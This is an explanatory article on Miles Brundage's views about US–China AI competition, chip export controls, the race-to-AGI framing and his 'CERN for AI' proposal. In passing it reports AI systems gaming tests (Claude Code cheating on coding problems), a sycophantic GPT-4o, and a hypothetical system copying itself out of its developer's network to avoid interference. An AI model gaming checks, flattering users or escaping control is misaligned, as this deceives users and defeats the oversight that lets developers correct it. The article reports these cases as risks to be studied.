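# Miles Brundage on US–China relations and the race to AGI

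## Who is Miles Brundage, and what has he written about China and AI?

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 until October 2024. He now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Since leaving OpenAI he has argued, mostly in his Substack newsletter, that the United States should compete hard with China over AI without treating the contest as a race that one country wins. He supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. He also wants the United States to negotiate AI safety rules with China, with ways for each government to verify that the other is complying.

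In most talk of an AI race, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Brundage dislikes the term. In his farewell post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he called it "overloaded" because it suggests that AGI will arrive all at once, whereas he thinks capabilities increase gradually. He still expects rapid progress. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. His timeline is close to that of many people who want America to race.

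### Career and research

Brundage earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University. *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, a think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, also lists posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's advanced research agency. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist on the policy team, then led policy research, and finally became senior advisor for AGI readiness, advising the executives and the board. His teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results.

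In those years, Brundage worked on how a developer can prove a statement about its own AI to people who have no reason to trust it, and much of his later writing on China grows out of that problem. He was the first-named author of a 2020 paper on this, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Governments have the same problem when each must show that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. Brundage called this a major barrier to arms control.

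He also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper describes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Most of this power comes from specialised chips in data centres. A government can find a large data centre, stop someone from buying chips, and count the chips that are sold, none of which is easy with an idea or a dataset. Very few firms make the best hardware. Nvidia in the United States designs leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies TSMC with essential machines.

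A trained model is much harder to contain because it consists of weights, which Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as "just a list of numbers". Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, but still needs chips to run it for many users. This is why he treats theft of weights and sales of chips as separate policy problems.

The idea of using compute to control AI is older than the 2024 paper. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy in the Cairo Review, traces the idea to AI safety circles and lists a 2018 report by Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark on malicious uses of AI among the idea's early sources. If this history is right, Brundage had a small part in the thinking behind the chip restrictions he now defends.

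Brundage said he left OpenAI because the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he thought he had done much of what he came to do. He also wanted independence because people often dismiss warnings about fast progress as hype when they come from inside a company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either.

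### The race framing and the case for it

Brundage opposes the view that the United States and China are racing to AGI and that whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, traces American fears of losing this race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg soon told the Senate that restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced broad export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for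 making them.

AGI became central to the argument after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The reasoning that took hold in Washington starts from the premise that AGI may be only a few years away and may arrive suddenly. Once AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. The leading country would then have a military and economic advantage that others could not undo. Anyone who accepts these premises has good reason to take serious risks to be first, because a country that is careful but loses would have no say in how the winner uses the technology.

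Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, turned this into a strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront those that refused with a superior military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* the same year that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity.

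Parts of the case hold even without a sudden leap to AGI. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, raised one of them with Brundage in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025). Schneider said that differences in growth rates largely settled the Cold War, so a country would rather have a hundred copies of a genius than five, for its economy as much as for its missiles. Brundage agreed that the United States gains from having the stronger AI sector. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter sits beside his in the RAND volume, makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the danger lies in the long, murky period before AGI, when governments must guess at each other's capabilities, and that moving through it faster and more openly could be safer.

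The argument against slowing down that is hardest for Brundage to dismiss comes from people who share his fears. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot do so unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. The argument depends on the claim that China will not slow down, which Thompson heard defended by many people who had just said they were no experts on China. Brundage's proposals amount to an attempt to find terms on which China would slow down.

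Donald Trump's second administration kept the slogan but changed the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Nvidia, which profits from those sales, called export controls "misguided". People have therefore used talk of a race to argue both for withholding chips and for selling them. Brundage agrees with Anthropic about the chips but disagrees with Amodei about the goal.

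Commercial interests recur throughout this history. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official came to see the story as a sales pitch for government money. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian AI safety bill would give China the lead. These interests are a reason to check the advocates' factual claims about China carefully, but they don't refute the argument about a decisive lead, and even the Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates believe it sincerely.

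### The October 2024 post

Brundage's farewell post discusses China mainly in two paragraphs on regulating frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Most of the post covers other topics, including his reasons for leaving, the fate of his team and the taxation of automated work.

Brundage wrote there that some people think democracies should race against autocracies. He answered that such a "zero-sum mentality", in which one side's gain counts as the other's equal loss, raises the odds of corner-cutting on safety and security, of an attack on Taiwan, and of "other very bad outcomes". He had just explained how distrust alone can lead developers to cut corners, even if none of them is reckless. A developer assumes that its rivals will skimp on safety, cannot find out whether they do, and suspects that even a sincere rival may change its mind later, so it skimps as well.

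He gave much less support for the Taiwan point, noting only that the island is central to the chip supply chain. The missing step is presumably that a government has more reason to risk using force if it expects to lose permanently. He made a version of this argument the following April.

Beyond dialogue, Brundage wanted researchers, companies, civil society and policymakers to find a way to keep Western AI from looking like a threat to other countries' safety "or regime stability". On regime stability, he disagrees with Amodei, whose strategy uses a lead in AI to press authoritarian governments to change. Brundage would reassure those governments that America is not using AI to unseat them, in the hope that they will then work with America on safety.

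Brundage considered it very likely that Western countries would continue to outcompete China by a wide margin. But he thought autocratic countries had enough hardware and algorithmic progress to build very sophisticated systems anyway, so "cooperation will be essential". He expected readers to find this naive and replied that international cooperation has often been essential to managing catastrophic risks, though he gave no examples there. He also supported export controls from the start, asking Congress in the same post to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them, so that someone in government would know where exported chips end up.

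### The main texts in order

- October 2024, Substack: *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Brundage rejects zero-sum thinking and names corner-cutting and Taiwan as the dangers.
- December 2024, Substack: *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He sketches a "CERN for AI", a shared civilian project that would pool the efforts of many countries and companies. The weekly round-up *AI #94* covered the post alongside OpenAI's partnership with the defence firm Anduril, news of that month.
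- Shortly before Trump took office in January 2025, Substack: *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, with Grace Werner. They float finer-grained export controls, under which chips could go to authoritarian countries if they carried location trackers and China accepted checks on misuse.
- 25 January 2025, ChinaTalk, cross-posted to his Substack: the interview with Schneider. Brundage defends export controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, on the ground that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive".
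- 2 February 2025, Substack: *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. He argues that no country will have a monopoly on superhuman AI.
- 23 April 2025, AI Frontiers, a magazine from the Center for AI Safety: Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First*. They recast the argument for a Republican White House, as a deal that Trump could strike with Beijing.
- 18 June 2025, Substack: *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He backs an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one and explains why it would not prevent every crisis.
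- September 2025, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House: "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", his chapter in the volume with Kreps. It is the fullest statement of the case, with four kinds of crisis and a programme of standards, checks and incentives.

*Emergency blog post*, which he published on 11 February 2025 about Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, mentions China only in a remark that nobody except China and Russia wants American AI to be easy for those two countries to steal.

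Brundage has adjusted his views over time. In October 2024 he listed "CERN for AI" among proposals too vague to judge, but by December he had written a long plan for one. In October he also expected a wide Western lead over China, but six months later he and Werner wrote that the gap had "closed substantially". He saw the narrower gap as a further reason to cooperate, and he supported export controls throughout.

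### AVERI

Brundage launched AVERI on 15 January 2026. Its founding idea, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), is that AI companies should not grade their own homework. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". He hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits even where no law requires them. In Rozenshtein and Brundage's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast interview from April, he discussed the weaknesses of state laws in California and New York, and the case for auditing whole companies instead of one model at a time.

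That agenda is largely domestic, but Brundage had linked it to China before the institute existed. While drafting his "CERN for AI", he was thinking of founding an organisation to help sceptical outsiders verify that an AI system is safe without making the system easier to steal. He named arms control as one area where this problem arises. In the RAND chapter he wrote that rigorous methods for auditing companies, combined with diplomacy and much faster research, could "build a bridge toward international verification" of agreements between states.

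## Can the United States keep the most powerful AI to itself?

Brundage wrote in his newsletter that his April 2025 article with Grace Werner was about balancing competition and cooperation "given the impossibility of an AGI monopoly". Most of his recommendations on China depend on that claim. If the United States could keep the most powerful AI to itself, it would need much less help from China to make AI safe.

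### Scale and skill

In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage says that building powerful AI takes scale and skill. By scale he means computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and by skill he means dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers who know how to use both. In the original method, researchers train a large neural network to predict the next words of a text and adjust it after each mistake. Over billions of sentences, the network learns grammar, facts and some rudimentary reasoning. At OpenAI, Brundage saw that using the same method on a larger scale kept producing better models.

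Brundage says that each time OpenAI reached a new level, other companies matched it within a few years at most, and typically within months, using a similar and fairly simple recipe. They usually spent much less, because by then they could use techniques that researchers around the world had published.

The follower in this pattern doesn't have to be American. Brundage and Werner say that China has more than enough skilled engineers and lacks only scale, and that Washington can't hold back China's supply of computing power forever. Brundage thinks China's chip industry is so far along, and its commitment to AI so strong, that only a ruinous war could stop it. Export controls can therefore affect when China gets very powerful AI, but they can't prevent it.

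Finally, he argues that coming second still brings great military and economic power. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is dangerous even if a rival has a better one.

The premise about skill looks stronger now than when he wrote. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, where holding back one company would not hold back the country.

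Two of his other posts from 2025 explain which parts of AI spread easily. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, Brundage argues that AI comes in amounts. A user can pay for a model to think longer, and a company can run more copies of it, but there is no threshold that only one organisation can cross. AI also spreads despite secrecy. OpenAI revealed very little about its reasoning model o1, yet the announcement alone set off research projects in many countries. Hardware spreads more slowly, and Brundage calls it more "viscous". Making chips means getting millions to billions of ideas right, while training a model on finished chips takes dozens to thousands. China has spent many hundreds of billions of dollars on chipmaking and is still behind.

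In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage mostly gives up on companies keeping algorithms secret, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He is more hopeful about model weights, which fill terabytes for a large model. Hardly anyone needs direct access to them, so a data centre can limit how fast data leaves the building. The United States might therefore keep a particular model to itself, but it could not keep others from learning to build a similar one.

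### What DeepSeek's R1 was

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before it answers. To make one, developers give an ordinary language model problems whose answers they can check, for example in mathematics and coding, and reward it for each success. Over many attempts, the model learns to break problems into parts and check its own work.

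OpenAI had done this first with o1 but had not published its method. Brundage told Schneider that he had spent months arguing with people who were sure that o1 used an elaborate search technique. DeepSeek got similar results with more or less plain reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training just described. Brundage put the delay between the two models at about two months. It was four months if counted from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, which still fits his pattern.

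Much of the excitement was about cost, because DeepSeek had reported spending only five or six million dollars on training. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, explained to a House committee in 2025 that this figure is misleading because it left out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, the fine-tuning after it, and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around a billion dollars. R1 is thus good evidence that a skilled team can catch up with a moderate number of chips. Brundage doesn't use it to argue that chips no longer matter, a claim it supports only weakly.

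Some commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and Brundage agreed in a narrow sense. The Soviet satellite of 1957 proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that Soviet technology was better overall. Other countries followed, and while competing they still had to avoid hitting each other's satellites. The comparison works for feasibility but is a weaker guide to the disadvantages of being second, because AI may be able to help its owner build better AI, which the first satellite could not do for satellites.

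### Why he still wants export controls

In the same essay, Brundage wrote that up-to-date and well-enforced controls on chips were "more important than ever" because reasoning models need a lot of computing power to run as well as to train. Every answer requires a long chain of thought, which he suspected was why DeepSeek had trouble serving the millions of people who rushed to try its app.

Brundage asked Schneider to consider an extreme case in which both countries had the best possible reasoning model. The country with more chips could run more copies, and would not have to choose between cyber security, homework and cancer research. "It's better to have an hour of Einstein's time than a minute," he said. On this view, controls limit how much AI China can use, even if they fail to limit how good its best model is.

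He also disagreed that R1 had made the controls pointless, arguing that if having fewer chips were an advantage, America could help its own companies by taking chips away from them. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that money was never the company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were.

Two months after the February essay, Brundage and Werner sounded less enthusiastic about the controls. They wrote that the controls had unintentionally pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip. They thought the controls had, on balance, slowed China's efforts to catch up, but were "only postponing the inevitable".

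The two positions are consistent. The February essay already says that China cannot be stopped entirely, and in January Brundage had granted that the controls encouraged efficiency. Someone can believe all of this and still want the delay and the larger share of the world's chips. The pieces differ mainly in purpose, since in February he was defending the controls against people who wanted to drop them, and in April he was arguing for a deal with Beijing on AI safety. The weak point in both is that he never estimates how long the controls would delay China. Six months and six years would both count as postponing the inevitable, but six months would leave little time for diplomacy.

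### Diminishing returns

Brundage and Werner also cite scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's computing power and its performance. Ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so "the US can't count on scaling forever".

To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose that a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing power then cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error takes roughly a million (2^20) times the computing power. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would have a model with an error only about 12% higher.

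That doesn't prove that several countries will end up with comparable AI, though it seems to help the country behind. A small drop in error can mean a large change in what a model can do. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei says that another tenfold increase in spending on training may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. The curve is also equally steep for both countries. If some decisive ability appears only below a certain error, the country with more chips may be the only one able to reach it.

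Improvements in AI methods give Brundage better support. Amodei guesses that they cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of four each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in about 20 months if it learned the same methods, though the leader would have advanced by then. Having less computing power would therefore delay the country without shutting it out, as Brundage describes.

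### Amodei's unipolar world

Amodei wrote his essay days after R1 came out, and he accepts most of the same facts. He considers DeepSeek's engineers very talented. He judged that V3, the language model R1 was built on, came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost much less, roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Like Brundage, he thought R1 strengthened the case for controls.

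He draws the opposite conclusion about monopoly. When training becomes cheaper, companies put the savings into a better model. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't have them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead permanent.

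R1 does little to refute this. Amodei points out that reasoning models were then so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the second stage of training brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore afford to keep up, but he expected that to end soon. He also doesn't think smuggling could close the gap, because $100 billion worth of chips is much harder to hide than $1 billion worth.

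The answer depends on how much scale the decisive systems need. Brundage's history covers models that a well-funded follower could afford to copy. If the next important step needs millions of chips, that history is a weaker guide. But Amodei's scenario also has a weakness, because the United States would have to both get far enough ahead and stay there to keep a monopoly. He partly admits this, saying only that a temporary lead could become durable and that it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last.

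Brundage told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies near the frontier. He made one testable prediction, that whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

### The gap in late 2026

Chinese companies are still near the frontier. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. He puts China six to eight months behind and says it isn't falling further back.

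Other estimates vary a good deal:

- **Cyberattack ability.** American and British government institutes tested K3 in July, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.
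- **General performance.** Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October a Chinese state newspaper gave a figure of about 3%, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- **Time.** Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese models with downloadable weights were four months behind, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow to nine months.

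Brundage's claim is about delay, so months are the most useful measure of the gap. Other measures can mislead. On the cyber test, K3 scored less than half as well as the American models, yet McGuire reports that the testers' findings put it only about six months behind. When models improve this fast, a short delay can mean a large difference in ability.

These figures support Brundage against anyone who expected the controls to shut China out, but they don't show that China can keep up alone. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and that the company used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of stronger ones, in this case from American companies. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, which is closer to Amodei's view that access to chips decides who stays near the frontier.

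People disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap with American AI. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. Brundage said in his March 2025 post that people sometimes overstate its effect.

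### Do the controls backfire?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) attacks the controls more directly, arguing that they may be speeding China up. Engineers short of chips look for efficient methods that their richer American rivals have little reason to seek. Once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. The commentary also says the controls can be evaded by buying chips on the black market or using chips in other countries over the internet.

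Brookings was right about the leaks, but the American government took almost two more years to write a rule against the second, remote access to chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that Brundage wanted Congress to fund properly, released the rule in November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,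 Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted to China.

The claim that controls speed China up is much harder to defend. It is true only if Chinese companies have advanced faster with few chips than they would have with many. DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't establish that, because American companies were also cutting their costs. Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

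Newer evidence suggests the opposite. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas. Z.AI, another leading Chinese company, missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027. The article's sources are anonymous, and the rule's effects are still forecasts. But these companies would have little reason to expect such delays if scarcity helped them overall.

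Scarcity does seem to encourage efficiency, as both Brookings and Brundage say. That same week Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Brundage told Schneider he wasn't sure whether the controls have also made China build its own chip industry faster. If they have, they could help China later even if they are slowing it now.

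### If AI automates AI research

Brundage himself raises the most serious difficulty for the no-monopoly argument. He concedes that the United States might create "dramatically better models than China" if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Amodei expects this process to make a lead last. Brundage replies that China would still be very powerful in second place.

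That reply works for some purposes, such as safety. China could still cause a catastrophe by accident or lose control of a system, so the United States would still have reason to want its cooperation. The reply works less well for military power, which often depends on how one side compares with the other. A large enough lead might make the second-best AI useless in a conflict.

An intelligence explosion would also make the speed at which followers caught up in the past a weaker guide to the future. They caught up quickly because researchers published their methods, employees changed jobs, and anyone could study a new model soon after its release. A company whose AI did most of its research could keep its discoveries and the resulting models to itself. It would also need chips to run its automated researchers, so an advantage in chips would matter more than it did in 2025. China might still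 follow, but a six-month delay would then cover much more progress. Brundage does not say how large the gap could become before second place stopped being worth much.

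## What does he think a race or an AGI "Manhattan Project" would lead to?

In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", his chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that a race will lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety, because being first brings large rewards, AI is hard to make safe, and a rival can get ahead while others take time for safety work. He expects the damage to grow as AI becomes more capable and armies come to rely on it. He also grants that competition has many benefits.

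### Why competitors cut corners

Developers train AI on more data than people can review and understand little of what happens inside a finished model. Training by trial and error can also reward the wrong behaviour. A coding system, for example, may learn to write something that only looks like a solution to the person checking it. In 2025 Brundage thought the best reason not to fear a given system was that it wasn't clever enough to do much harm. He expected that to change soon, after which safety would depend on the quality of the safeguards.

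He gives three kinds of evidence that competition is already weakening those safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their protections if rivals did so. Outside testing had also become shorter, with companies typically reporting a few days to a few weeks of it before a release, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that testers may have become faster, but he argues that if that were the whole explanation, companies would be fixing more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

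He cites RAND researchers who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled government hackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. A careful leader in the race could therefore have its model stolen by someone less careful.

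The policies are the best evidence, because the companies say in them how they may respond to rivals. The rest could have other causes, since good security is expensive even for a company with no competitors. Almost all of the evidence also concerns American companies competing with one another. An agreement with Beijing would not relieve that pressure, but a national project that merged the companies might. The evidence supports common rules for the industry more directly than it supports a deal with China.

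### Four kinds of crisis

Brundage assumes that private companies will keep leading AI development and that armed forces will adopt their systems despite slow procurement, because caution puts them at too great a disadvantage when rivals are less cautious. He then describes four crises that could follow.

A flash war would resemble the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. One side's military AI would react to a supposed threat, the other side's AI would react to that, and the fighting would escalate before anyone understood what was happening. In earlier crises, leaders had a little time to talk. Brundage thinks even a hotline might be too slow unless governments prepare for this case in advance.

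In a preemptive war, a government attacks because it believes a rival is about to get AI that it could not withstand, such as a system able to disable the government's nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union needed years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable balance. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months, or leaders could believe that it had.

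Terrorists, criminals or even one person with enough money could also use AI to make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Such attacks used to require specialists and costly laboratories, and AI could replace much of that expertise. The attackers wouldn't need the best model, and Brundage expects "good enough" models to spread faster than effective safeguards.

The last crisis is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Brundage says it is getting easier to build systems that can work out what people want, but making sure they act on it is harder. A system with an innocent goal, such as advancing mathematics, might copy itself out of its developer's network so that nobody could interfere.

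Of these four outcomes, only the two kinds of war require rival powers. A terrorist with a capable model or a system that escaped control would be dangerous even if the United States had no rival, although a race leaves less time to guard against either. Brundage calls an international crisis or worse "likely the default outcome" of current policy, but he gives no probability for any of the four.

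### How Beijing might react

In April 2025, Brundage and Werner described a more specific route to conflict. If the United States used AI mainly to gain military supremacy and stir up dissent inside China, the Communist Party might conclude that American AI threatened its rule. The Party might then cut corners on safety, merge China's AI companies into a national champion, attack weak points in the chip supply chain, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

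China could also rush to build a data centre using 5 or 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of five to ten large nuclear reactors. The two authors thought China could do this much faster than the United States because it is better at expanding its energy supply. An American attempt to secure a lead might then help China close the gap in computing power.

They wrote that the Party did not seem to see AI in this way "quite yet", and they cited no Chinese official or document to show how it would respond if it did. The warning is a plausible inference from how governments behave when they fear for their survival, and it gives Washington a reason to be careful what it says about its aims.

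### The commission's proposal

Five months before that article, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had recommended an open race to AGI. The top recommendation of the 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

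The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission had given no specific investment strategies.

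The commissioners gave their reasons in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and benefit economically for decades. They called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, but found that in AI the United States was ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power.

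One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published by Obsolete the day the report came out, objects that the report's 793 pages contain no evidence for this. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI aimed for a trillion-yuan industry by 2030, which looks more like ordinary industrial growth than a rush to superhuman AI.

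The commission's argument could hold even if China isn't racing, since a head start could be valuable anyway, but the urgency of a wartime programme is much harder to justify without a competitor. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what America would do after winning. Gwern thought an American success would probably start China racing in earnest, and saw no plan for using the year or so of advantage that might remain.

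Brundage does not appear to have responded to the commission directly. He came closest the following month, in a post on a "CERN for AI" that compared his own idea with a "Manhattan Project for AI". He said that neither term had an agreed meaning and that the two projects might have much in common, especially on security. He associated CERN with global and civilian aims and the Manhattan Project with national and military ones, and he preferred the former. But he said he would have more of an opinion on a Manhattan Project once he saw a detailed proposal.

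He did warn in the same post that other countries could see a secretive project as an attempt to race ahead, whether or not it was one. A public programme with "racing" in its stated purpose would seem to invite the reaction from Beijing that he and Werner later feared. This is an inference from his arguments, which he didn't apply to the commission's plan himself.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share instruments that would be very expensive to build alone. In November 2024, as Transformer reported, Brundage complained that the industry was spreading too little safety and security "butter" over too much "bread". The best security engineer can help only one company, which may not be the one with the most powerful AI. He proposed bringing the experts together in one project, which would also be far enough ahead to slow down when safety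 required it.

Brundage set out four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. **Security.** Companies and governments design chips and data centres that are very hard to rob or tamper with. America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break in.
2. **Safety.** Companies let their rivals' experts look for faults in their models, and agree on a plan for building more capable ones. The public helps to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level.
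3. **Capability.** The members pool computing power, engineers and secret methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step.
4. **Distribution.** The project shares the benefits through remote access, weaker versions of its models, and discoveries in fields such as medicine.

Brundage puts security first because any advance the project made would probably be stolen without it. To keep the project's leaders from gaining too much power, he would require wide agreement for the most serious decisions and leave some to people chosen at random.

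He expected members to join gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on. Nobody would have to take a large commercial or military risk all at once. Members could also make conditional commitments, which would bind them only once enough others had signed.

Brundage wanted the United States to lead from the start, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and from countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He set no date for China to join, but he thought the question could not wait long because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's importance in chipmaking. He saw "a serious possibility" of both powers taking part if the first step went well and outsiders could see this.

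The obvious precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, is discouraging. The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage admits that his plan might fail in the same way, but he points to some differences. His project would cover only the most advanced AI, whereas the Baruch Plan covered all nuclear fission. AI began in private companies, so it involves different people and incentives from a weapons programme. AI's supply chain is also easier to control. ASML is the only maker of one essential chipmaking machine, which costs about $100 million, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply.

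These differences make an AI agreement easier to enforce, but they do less to reduce mistrust. The Soviet Union objected that America would keep its bombs until a control system was working. China could raise a similar objection to joining a project that America and its allies had already designed and begun.

### One project far ahead

In the CERN post, Brundage wanted the shared project to have such a large lead that a small rival could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely. This seems to conflict with what he wrote two months later, that superhuman AI "won't be monopolized".

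The two views are compatible once China joins the project. His later claim is about a single country, and a project that included both powers would have no outside rival with comparable chips and engineers. Until China joined, however, the project would be an American-led group trying to stay well ahead of China, which is close to the strategy he later rejected.

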